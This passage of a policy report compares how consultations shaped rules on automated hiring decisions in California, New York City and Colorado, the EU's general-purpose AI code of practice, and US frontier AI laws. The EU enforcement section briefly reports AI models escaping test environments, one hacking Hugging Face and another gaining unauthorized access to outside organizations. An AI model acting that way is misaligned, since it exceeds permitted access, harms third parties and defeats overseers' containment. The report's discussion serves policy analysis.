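Federal averages are also a poor guide to contentious rules. The EPA's air-pollution rules drew about 40 comments each, and often no public interest group took part. California's privacy rules drew hundreds of comments, and consumer and labor groups opposed many of the changes businesses wanted. If business does best when it is unopposed, its comments alone should have had less effect on California's main definition than the EPA figures suggest. The federal research is a better guide to the smaller edits, such as those to the definitions of housing and financial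 services, which few people outside the affected industries were likely to contest.

None of these federal and state studies covers a city agency. New York's rules fit the finding that much of the important work on a rule happens before an agency proposes it, but the federal research can't show who influenced the city's first draft.

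## Why some definitions narrowed and others did not

The federal studies find patterns across dozens or even thousands of rules, and four rulemakings are too few to show patterns that way. But all four agencies had to decide how much human involvement in a decision matters when software has scored an applicant. Every version of their definitions can therefore be applied to the same hypothetical employer.

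### One employer and 1,000 applicants

Suppose an employer's software scores 1,000 job applicants from 0 to 100. It rejects the 700 who score below 60, and nobody opens their files. A recruiter reads the other 300 files along with their scores and hires 10 people. She knows what the score measures, is free to ignore it, and gives it real weight, but less than she gives work experience.

| Version | The 700 nobody read | The 300 the recruiter read |
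|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules, December 2023 draft | In | In |
| California privacy rules, March and November 2024 drafts | In | Probably in, since the score is arguably a key factor |
| California privacy rules, May 2025 draft and final text | In | Out |
| New York City, final rule | In | Out, because experience counts for more |
| California Civil Rights Council, final rules | In | In |
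| Colorado, Standard 1 | In | In, because the score is more than trivial |
| Colorado, Standard 2 | In | Probably out, if the employer can document the recruiter's review |

Every version of the definition covers the 700 applicants. Apart from a few requests that the agencies refused, the dispute over human involvement was about people like the 300, whose scores influence a recruiter's decision but don't determine it.

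An employer in Colorado might still argue that the rules do not cover the 700. Standard 1, as the Colorado Department of Law proposed it, let a firm defend itself with evidence that the decision-maker "did not view the ADMT output", which is true of all 700. The argument should fail, because the evidence has to show that the output was trivial or played no part in the decision, and here the output alone determined the decision. The employer could also say that a person chose the cut-off of 60 and the software only applied it. But Standard 1 accepted fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average, as a defense only if they were something "other" than the software's output.

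The problem with the 300 is that both August standards presumed influence only when the output was "consistent with the outcome", and neither explained how to apply that test to a score. All 290 people the recruiter rejected had passed the employer's own cut-off, so the employer could argue that each rejection went against the software. A rejected applicant who scored 62 would answer that 62 is low compared with 95. The adopted rules may avoid this dispute, because the trigger Staney quotes requires only that the employer reviewed the score.

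Some duties owed because of the 700 also benefit the 300. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California requires a business to give people notice at or before the time it collects their information. The employer can't know then who will score below 60, so all 1,000 get the notice. In New York City, the audit tests the tool itself, so one covered use is enough to require an audit.

Automated decision-making rules give the people they cover stronger rights in some states than in others. In California, covered job applicants can find out how the software scored them, but the employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software only assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. In Colorado, covered applicants get an explanation and can ask for human review.

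### The same employer without the cut-off

Now suppose the employer drops the cut-off and sends the recruiter all 1,000 files with their scores. If she reads every file properly, the 700 move into the table's right-hand column. California's privacy rules and New York City's rule then cover none of the applicants, so the employer doesn't have to give notice or get an audit. In Colorado under Standard 2, the employer has a good defense for all 1,000 decisions. Nothing changes under the Civil Rights Council's rules, and little changes under Standard 1. The software is the same, and the recruiter may well hire the same 10 people.

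The 700 may not be worse off. They lose a notice, but a person reads their applications, which many of them would prefer. A narrow definition rewards employers for switching to human review. Crenshaw made a related point for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in October, complaining that Colorado's presumption weakened the incentive to have people review decisions.

The argument depends on the recruiter actually reading each file. In one eight-hour day, she can spend 96 seconds on each of 300 files but only about 29 seconds on each of 1,000. She may well sort the list by score and stop around the 300th name. In that case the software has again rejected 700 people by itself, and both California's and New York's definitions cover those rejections. But a regulator could no longer find a cut-off in the software's settings, so someone would have to prove where the recruiter stopped reading.

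Colorado's adopted rules handle this case better because the employer has to produce the evidence, including evidence of whether the recruiter had enough time. Spending 29 seconds on each file would be hard to defend.

### The four rulemakings compared

| | California privacy agency | New York City | California Civil Rights Council | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the definition narrowed | March 2024, before the formal proposal; May 2025, after the first formal comments | Before the first public draft, with a small cut in December 2022 | October 2024, slightly | In the legislature in May 2026; again between the August and October drafts |
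| What the statute fixed | Very little: it did not define ADMT | "Substantially assist or replace", with no measure of "substantially" | A ban on discrimination, whatever tool the employer uses | Most of the definition, but not the meaning of "de minimis" |
| Main duties that follow from coverage | Notice, access, and in some cases an opt-out or appeal | Yearly independent audit, published results, notice | Keeping data for four years | Notice, then explanation, correction and human review after an adverse decision |
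| How specific business comments were | Named words to delete and supplied replacements | Named parts of the test to delete | Mostly general objections; one proposed a new threshold after the first revision | Chose between two texts the department had written |
| Elected officials | The governor and 18 legislators pressed for cuts | No known intervention on the definition | No known intervention | The governor's work group and the legislature rewrote the law; an elected attorney general adopted the rules |

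Colorado's entry in the first row does not show that the 2026 act also broadened the law to cover technology that isn't AI. Legislators dealt with the most ordinary tools separately, by listing examples of technologies that are not ADMT. Byte Back (2026) counts sixteen such examples in the statute, three of which presume that a person takes part in the analysis.

### Business comment

If business comments drove the changes, definitions should have narrowed where businesses asked for it. Colorado's choice of Standard 2 and California's May 2025 revision both fit this prediction well.

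The Civil Rights Council is the main counterexample to the idea that industry comments narrowed definitions. The U.S. Chamber objected directly to the word "facilitates," but the Council kept it through two revisions. New York City also fits the idea poorly, because its rule was already narrow when formal comments began, and the clearest later change to its definition of machine learning made that definition broader.

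Specific comments may work better than general ones. In California, CalChamber supplied the phrase "without human involvement", while the Chamber's letter to the Council mostly explained why "facilitates" was too broad. But specific comments failed in New York City, both from the Chamber, which named the parts of the test it wanted removed, and from critics, who named the parts they wanted loosened.

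A better defense of this explanation is that businesses had less to gain from a narrower definition at the Council, because discrimination law would have applied to their hiring decisions anyway. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, since anyone can say after a request fails that businesses didn't care much about it.

### Political pressure

The text changed most in public view in the two places where elected officials openly intervened. In California, the large cuts followed months of contact between the governor's office and the privacy agency. In Colorado, Governor Polis signed the 2024 act only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it, according to the National Law Review, and after repeated deadlocks the legislature adopted his work group's framework "largely intact". The Civil Rights Council faced no known intervention and kept its broad definition.

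New York City counts against this explanation. Its rule, like California's, would leave out the 300, but no elected official is known to have asked for that. The elected city council had written the broader wording. The mayor may have pressed for the change privately, but there is no evidence of it.

California's first narrowing doesn't fully fit this pattern either. In April 2025 Newsom wrote that his office had been raising concerns "over the last year", which suggests it began in the spring of 2024. The privacy agency had already changed "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate" by March 2024. Newsom's phrase is loose enough that his staff could have started earlier, but technology companies had certainly been lobbying the agency since 2023.

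Political pressure also can't easily explain why Colorado chose Standard 2, because the governor and legislature had finished their work by then. xAI's lawsuit was the only remaining source of pressure, and there is no evidence that it affected the choice.

### Correction of overbroad drafting

Some edits removed only things that no regulator had wanted to cover. For example, CCIA worried in its July 2026 letter to Colorado that the statute's word "constraining" could be misread to cover forecasting systems. A system that predicts a shift will need 40 workers doesn't pick them, but its forecast limits how many people a manager can assign. The presumption in the department's August draft applied only to an output that "pertains to the individual." Workers lose little from that limit. It may not have come from CCIA's letter, though, since the statute already defined ADMT by reference to decisions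 about individuals. The Civil Rights Council's switch to "employment benefit" was a similar fix.

California's privacy rules fit this explanation poorly. The exemptions and the "key factor" test of March 2024 had already dealt with most accidental coverage. The agency's example of a hiring score used as a key factor shows that it meant to cover people like the 300, but in May 2025 it removed them from the rules' scope.

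A regulator can change its mind about which risks deserve regulation, and the agency said it wanted to focus on higher-risk uses. But that is a change of policy, which needs a different explanation from the correction of a mistake. The Civil Rights Council had the same concern about ordinary software and addressed it through exemptions, leaving "facilitates" unchanged.

### Copying between jurisdictions

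Agencies and lobbyists plainly read each other's texts. The Civil Rights Council's phrase matches a 2019 bill in Congress, and California's test of human involvement resembles both European guidelines and Colorado's 2023 privacy rules. After California narrowed its definition, business groups cited the narrower version in arguments elsewhere. In July 2026, fourteen months after the revision, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Colorado ADMT Comments* (2026) that Colorado's definitions of ADMT and "materially influence" were broader than California's. CCIA made the same comparison.

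Colorado is also the best evidence that copying doesn't decide the outcome. The legislature could have copied California's finished rules, but it wrote "make, guide or assist" instead. The department then had a narrow model that businesses recommended and a broader one from its own state. According to Mondaq, the governor's work group had excluded uses that were "merely incidental, trivial, or clerical", which is very close to Standard 1's "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The department drafted both options and chose Standard 2, but it kept a presumption that is not in California's rules.

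The two California agencies, which worked at the same time under the same governor, are another example. The privacy agency said that its May 2025 wording on exempt tools harmonized with the Council's rules, yet the same revision moved its definition of ADMT further from the Council's. Agencies can find precedents for both broad and narrow definitions, so copying explains the wording of these rules better than their scope.

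### What fits all four

None of the four explanations covers every case by itself. An account based on how much room the statute left to shape the definition, and how many duties depended on being covered, fits the cases better. The privacy agency and New York City had the most room, and their definitions alone determined whether an employer had to give notices or pay for an audit. Both final rules leave out the 300. The Civil Rights Council also had room, but narrowing its definition would have spared employers little beyond some record-keeping. Colorado's duties are substantial, but the legislature had fixed most of the definition, so the department could narrow it only through the meaning of "de minimis".

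On this account, comments and political pressure matter most where an agency has discretion and employers have money at stake. Comments and pressure can also reinforce each other. In California, the governor's letter gave the board a reason to cut provisions, and CalChamber's letter listed ones to remove.

This explanation was formed after the results were known, so it should carry less weight. With four cases and five features to compare, several other explanations would fit about as well. A rulemaking would be strong evidence against this explanation if the statute left the definition open, the duties were expensive, and the agency still kept a broad test.

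The four cases are also unusually prominent, which is why this report includes them. Governors and national trade associations are more likely to notice a prominent rule, so politicians probably intervene less often than these cases suggest. The cases provide little evidence about an obscure state rule that draws five comments.

The four cases are also not independent, because the U.S. Chamber commented in all of them and CCIA commented in both California's privacy rulemaking and Colorado's. These groups used a win in one place as an argument in the next. If the Chamber's lawyers got better at commenting between 2022 and 2026, what looks like a difference between agencies would be the effect of the lawyers' experience.

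The consumer advocates EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America also took part in both the California and Colorado rulemakings. California's privacy agency had refused to include reviewers' time in its rules, but Colorado's rules now mention it. An argument that California rejected may have succeeded in Colorado, though it is not clear who asked Colorado to include it.

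## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The American rules cover software that scores people. The European Union has consulted on detailed rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and published the final text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on July 10, 2025. The code is therefore the closest completed test of how consultation shapes rules for frontier AI. AI companies won several important changes, most of which made it harder for regulators or outside experts to delay a release. But some duties remained despite the companies' objections, and others became more precise from draft to draft.

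### A voluntary code attached to a binding law

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

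The Act states those four duties in one short paragraph, and the code turns them into procedures. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The early drafts of the code also stated that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

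### Drafting by independent chairs

Thirteen outside experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired four working groups. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, selected the experts and gave them legal advice.

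The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 on the first draft. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, 27 days over Christmas for the second and 19 days for the third. California, by comparison, requires at least 45 days for comment on a new proposal.

Unlike a California agency, the chairs had no duty to answer every comment. But they added boxes to the December draft explaining many of their changes, and in some they named model providers as the source of an objection. Such direct evidence of influence is unusual; California's privacy agency seldom identified who had persuaded it.

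The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers. Such meetings would count as ex parte contact in an American rulemaking, although the chairs disclosed that the workshops took place.

An American company that dislikes a final rule can sue. European providers also had leverage, but it came from being able to refuse to sign the code. If the largest developers had all refused, the code would have been of little use, so the chairs had a reason to keep them willing to sign. This leverage was limited because a company that refuses must still obey the Act.

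### The main provisions from draft to draft

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | A selected list, plus optional additional risks | Four, plus a search for others |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only under certain conditions | Required, with two exceptions |
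| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents; near-misses encouraged | Serious incidents, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before the decision to release | By the time of release | By the time of release, with a possible delay of 15 business days |

The March 2025 draft mainly reorganized and simplified the text. It had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The December draft had 19, and the final text has 10. These totals are a poor measure of how strict each version was, because the chairs merged many commitments.

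### Which risks count as systemic

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) told signatories to treat six things as systemic risks:

- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

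By March 2025, discrimination and automated research were no longer on the mandatory list. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had also commented on New York City's hiring rules, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had moved discrimination and privacy to an optional list. The organization pointed out that the Act's preamble mentions both.

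The disagreement was about what makes a risk systemic. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, a risk is systemic only if those capabilities cause it. A model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous because of its capabilities, whereas even a crude model can discriminate against job applicants. CDT thought the chairs had required too strict a causal link. A biased model can do far more damage if thousands of employers use it, and companies are more likely to adopt a capable model.

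Both readings have support in the Act, so this change is less clearly a concession to industry than some of the others. It also left a gap, because the duties that California and Colorado impose fall mostly on the employers and lenders that use the software, while a developer is often better placed to find a bias built into its model.

The final text partly restored what the March draft had removed. It names four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a set process to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they can still conclude that discrimination by their model isn't a systemic risk.

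Automated AI research remained in the final text only as a capability that can contribute to other risks. Its removal from the main list may later look premature. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, on October 9, 2026, the Commission called a special meeting of its expert panel on AI to discuss topics including "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

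### Testing by outsiders

Commenters split most clearly over outside evaluation. The November draft called for signatories to ensure that the AI Office or other qualified evaluators independently tested a model before its release. Some commenters wanted the chairs to make this provision stricter, and others wanted the testing to be entirely voluntary.

Model providers wanted the requirement for outside evaluation weakened. They said that few qualified evaluators existed, that the testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that companies could end up needing approval before every release. The December draft responded to all three objections. It required outside evaluation only under certain conditions, let a company explain why it couldn't arrange one, and made clear that a company could reject an evaluator's recommendations.

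The shortage of evaluators was a real problem, and the chairs had raised it themselves in November, when they asked how the code should allow for the "current immaturity of the industry". But a shortage justifies a temporary exception better than a permanent one, because fewer evaluators will go into business if companies don't have to hire them.

The final text partly returned to the November version. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one already on the market, or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The exception for similar models helps companies that are catching up more than those at the frontier, since nothing on the market is comparable to the most capable model. The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse, because the company decides how much time and money to offer evaluators.

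The December draft strengthened the rules on testing after release. The November draft had offered only general support for independent researchers. The December draft added a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test a model in good faith. It also proposed measuring whether companies gave researchers access within 30 days and let them publish after 60. The chairs noted that few people had objected to this provision. Companies had less to lose from it, since testing after release can't delay a launch.

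### What the AI Office gets to read, and when

The November draft required companies to send the AI Office a safety report before the decision it concerned, in particular before putting a new model on the market. In December the chairs moved the deadline to the time of release. They wrote that they had "clarified" when the report was due, and that providers feared an earlier deadline "might suggest requiring approval before deployment".

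The November wording was plain, so this was a change, not a clarification. A regulator can read a report in advance without having the power to block a release, though the providers' worry about approval had some legal basis, since the Act doesn't require companies to get a license before releasing a model. If a company's report showed that it had tested a model for help with biological weapons only in English, the AI Office could use two weeks' notice to ask for tests in other languages before millions of people had access to the model. The December draft only encouraged companies to give that much notice. The final text kept the later deadline and lets a company acting in good faith take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

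The chairs also dropped a requirement that the report be the same one the company used for its own decision. Some commenters had said that the rule was onerous and that lawyers might start vetting staff research on risks before anyone could write it down. This is a serious concern, because a company is less safe when its employees avoid recording bad news. But without the rule, the AI Office may read a more polished account than the one executives saw. As a partial substitute, the December draft required companies to set out their reasoning from evidence to decision and to state what would invalidate their conclusions.

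The changes reduced the public's access to information more than the AI Office's. The November draft would have had signatories publish their reports with sensitive parts removed. Under the final text, they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Providers won only some of their arguments about paperwork. They objected to having to estimate a model's computing power before training it. The chairs kept the requirement, replying that a company was unlikely to begin such an expensive project without a reasonable estimate. However, the chairs let a company skip notifying the AI Office about a model if it had strong reason to believe it would never put the model on the EU market. This exemption covers some models that a company trains only for its own use.

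### Serious incidents and near-misses

The November draft would have required developers to have a process for reporting near-misses, such as a model escaping its test environment and staff shutting it down minutes before it damages another company's computers. The December draft only encouraged such reports. The chairs explained that one passage of the November draft had mentioned near-misses and another had not. They could have resolved this inconsistency by keeping the stronger version, but they chose the weaker one and didn't attribute the choice to providers. Commenters had been positive about incident reporting and mostly wanted clearer definitions.

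The December draft also told companies to concentrate on the kinds of incident easiest to identify: deaths and injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It left out violations of fundamental rights, although the Act's definition of a serious incident includes them.

The final text improved the definition, which now covers violations of fundamental rights. It also replaced "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which make a late report much easier to prove. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

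### Who wanted what

The chairs' notes describe well what providers wanted in December, but describe poorly what everyone else wanted. They usually group academics, civil society and other participants as "other stakeholders", who "strongly emphasise" the importance of mandatory testing before release. The notes therefore do not make clear whether academics as a group wanted anything different from campaigners.

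Some companies objected to the whole approach. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation in the EU. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the code. The letter resembles Governor Newsom's intervention in California, but there is less evidence of its effect. The changes to outside testing and safety reports came in December 2024, months before news of the letter, and the chairs attributed them to providers.

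In March 2025, by contrast, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, to express "grave concern". ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their complaint that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had agreed. Their letter may have helped widen the search for risks in the final text, although CDT and others wanted similar changes.

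#### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl published their account in April 2025. Using interviews and lobbying papers, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the two groups said had privileged access.

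In their own description of the process in December, the chairs had openly listed the provider workshops, along with meetings with member states and the European Parliament. They stressed that the AI Office had chosen them as chairs partly for their independence and lack of financial interests. This is a good answer to any charge that the workshops were secret, but a weaker one to the charge of unequal access, because a civil society group with one speaking slot among hundreds of participants can't argue a point the way a company can in a small workshop.

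There is a good case for some separate meetings, because only a few companies train these models, and they know how long an evaluation takes and what could leak from a report. But the chairs could have learned this in workshops where other participants could respond. Publishing each company's requests would also have helped, and the December notes partly did this by summarizing them.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation that June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission was meeting bilaterally with a few leading US companies and showing the latest text only to them. Comments on the March draft had closed on March 30, and the public saw no new version until July 10. If the allegation is correct, those companies could object to the current wording while everyone else had seen only the March draft. An American agency would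 normally have had to reopen comments after a major change.

Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the same campaigners were preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

The requirements for outside testing, incident deadlines and the search for additional risks were all stronger in the final text than in December, so the texts don't suggest that private access in the last months gave companies whatever they wanted. The clearest concessions came earlier, within five weeks of the first draft, and the chairs explained them publicly. But it is impossible to tell what the final text would have contained if everyone had seen the same drafts.

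### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, to train it. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) notes that providers of these models must notify the Commission. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act.

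The Act sets no compute threshold for the lower category, general-purpose models as a whole, so the European Commission set one in guidelines. It first ran a targeted consultation, which it announced in *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*. The working document suggested 10²² operations. The July 2025 guidelines raised this to 10²³ and apply it to models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

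This tenfold increase narrowed the rules during a consultation, much as the American definitions narrowed, but different companies benefited. A small developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²² operations would have been above the proposed threshold but is below the final one. Frontier developers gained nothing, because their models far exceed both thresholds.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose a bank takes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and uses another 10²⁰ to train it on the bank's own documents. To become a provider, the bank would have to use more than 10²⁴ operations, which is 10,000 times as many. A company that passes the threshold is responsible only for its modification, a principle the chairs had also endorsed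 in December.

The rule spares thousands of ordinary business users, but its threshold is based on the amount of extra training rather than the danger of the resulting model. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training and would usually stay below the threshold.

Compute thresholds leave less room for argument than terms like "substantially" or "de minimis". A developer can't bring a model under the threshold by adding a human reviewer. But a fixed threshold can become outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The Commission can update the criteria for systemic risk, which would start a new argument about scope.

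### Who signed

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, approved the code in August 2025. It also reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

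Meta refused to sign despite concessions on testing and reporting. It said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, whereas the members of the European Parliament had complained that the drafts fell short of it. The concessions may have helped persuade the other large developers, but those companies also had a strong reason to sign because the code gave them a recognized way to comply.

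### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, which remain its first choice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission can now demand information and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

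Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. With so few people, the office has to depend heavily on companies' own reports and on outside evaluators, so the concessions on both may have mattered more than they appeared to in 2024.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. By then two companies had disclosed serious failures. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

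OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

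The companies may have a strong defense, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The Commission could argue that the exemption protects experiments on models that never reach the market, and that a company that sells a model must have managed the risks of building it. The December draft of the code similarly told signatories to assess risks during training and before using a model internally. A court might still decide that a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities that legislators exempted.

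## Frontier AI rules in the United States: what the evidence predicts

By December 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier AI, and each legislature wrote the main definitions itself. Agencies therefore have less room to change the scope of these laws than California's privacy agency had with its ADMT rules. But the laws leave a few important terms open, and bills in Congress would leave much bigger decisions to the Commerce Department. The earlier rulemakings give some basis for predicting which terms will narrow, and when.

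### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report their largest training runs. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was meant to carry out an executive order President Biden had signed in October 2023. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), developers would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The proposal also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections of at least 300 gigabits per second.

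Biden's order had required the department to define these technical conditions and keep them up to date, which gave the agency power over the rule's scope. Before the public could comment on the proposal, the agency narrowed the condition on network speed, which the order had temporarily set at 100 gigabits per second.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds. But the presidential election mattered more than the comments. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had adopted a final rule. Three days later he signed an order that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, directs agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI.

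### Three state laws with similar definitions

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. Smaller developers whose models exceed the computing threshold must publish a simpler report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required companies to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

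California's Legislature kept control of the definitions in its frontier AI law. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology will reassess some of them every year, starting by 2027. The department can recommend a new definition of "frontier model", but the Legislature would have to adopt it.

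New York's RAISE Act gives an agency more power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, and the March 2026 amendments brought it closer to California's law. Colorado's governor had also signed a broad AI law and then pressed for a rewrite.

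The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines the main terms but lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules "as needed" and consider further reporting duties. The office could, for example, require developers to send it their safety frameworks or provide more information after an incident.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Its legislature also put the definitions in the statute, and they closely track California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as going significantly further than the other two states. But according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the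 audit tests whether companies comply with "their own standards". A company could therefore make its audit easier to pass by promising less in its framework.

### What Congress might leave to agencies

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill defines its main terms but leaves several decisions to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would use notice-and-comment rulemaking to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the private organizations that assess the largest developers, and write criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification". The deadline for all three would be 180 days after the bill became law. The official could also raise the thresholds that determine which developers and models the law covers.

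Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding certain duties for AI developers, but the revision would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office had released only a summary by November 29, so the powers in the July text may also change.

Two other bills would give the government more power over models themselves. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how quickly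 a developer's capabilities grow. Under either bill, comments could affect what companies may build or sell, as well as what they must disclose.

The White House has meanwhile been working outside this process. Hess (2026) wrote in July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, that a voluntary framework for testing models before release was almost ready but it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model. An agency that settles such a question in a voluntary agreement doesn't have to publish drafts or answer comments, so companies may influence the scope without leaving a record that outsiders can examine.

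### The terms most open to argument

The table compares New York's amended law with the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Term | New York | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification | Not defined; developers describe how they decide | A significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary; Commerce would write the criteria |
| Internal use | Developers review risks when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law doesn't define | Developers review risks when deciding on any internal use |
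| Safety incident involving stolen model weights or loss of control | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts even if nobody is hurt |
| Catastrophic risk from weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "not publicly available" with those weapons or with cyber weapons |

Suppose a developer releases a model in January and in April lets it control users' computers. If the change is a substantial modification, New York requires a new transparency report. The developer might argue that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, haven't changed. A safety group might answer that a model with control of a computer can do much more damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition helps a little because it counts new features as substantial modifications, but only if they make a risk assessment necessary, so the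 parties would then argue about when an assessment is necessary.

Internal use matters because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research for months before selling it. New York defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't trigger a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, every three months or on another agreed schedule. These summaries are required regardless of how much a developer uses a model, but it must review the risks before use only if it will use the model "extensively". A developer could argue that use by 50 researchers is not extensive, even if they run thousands of copies.

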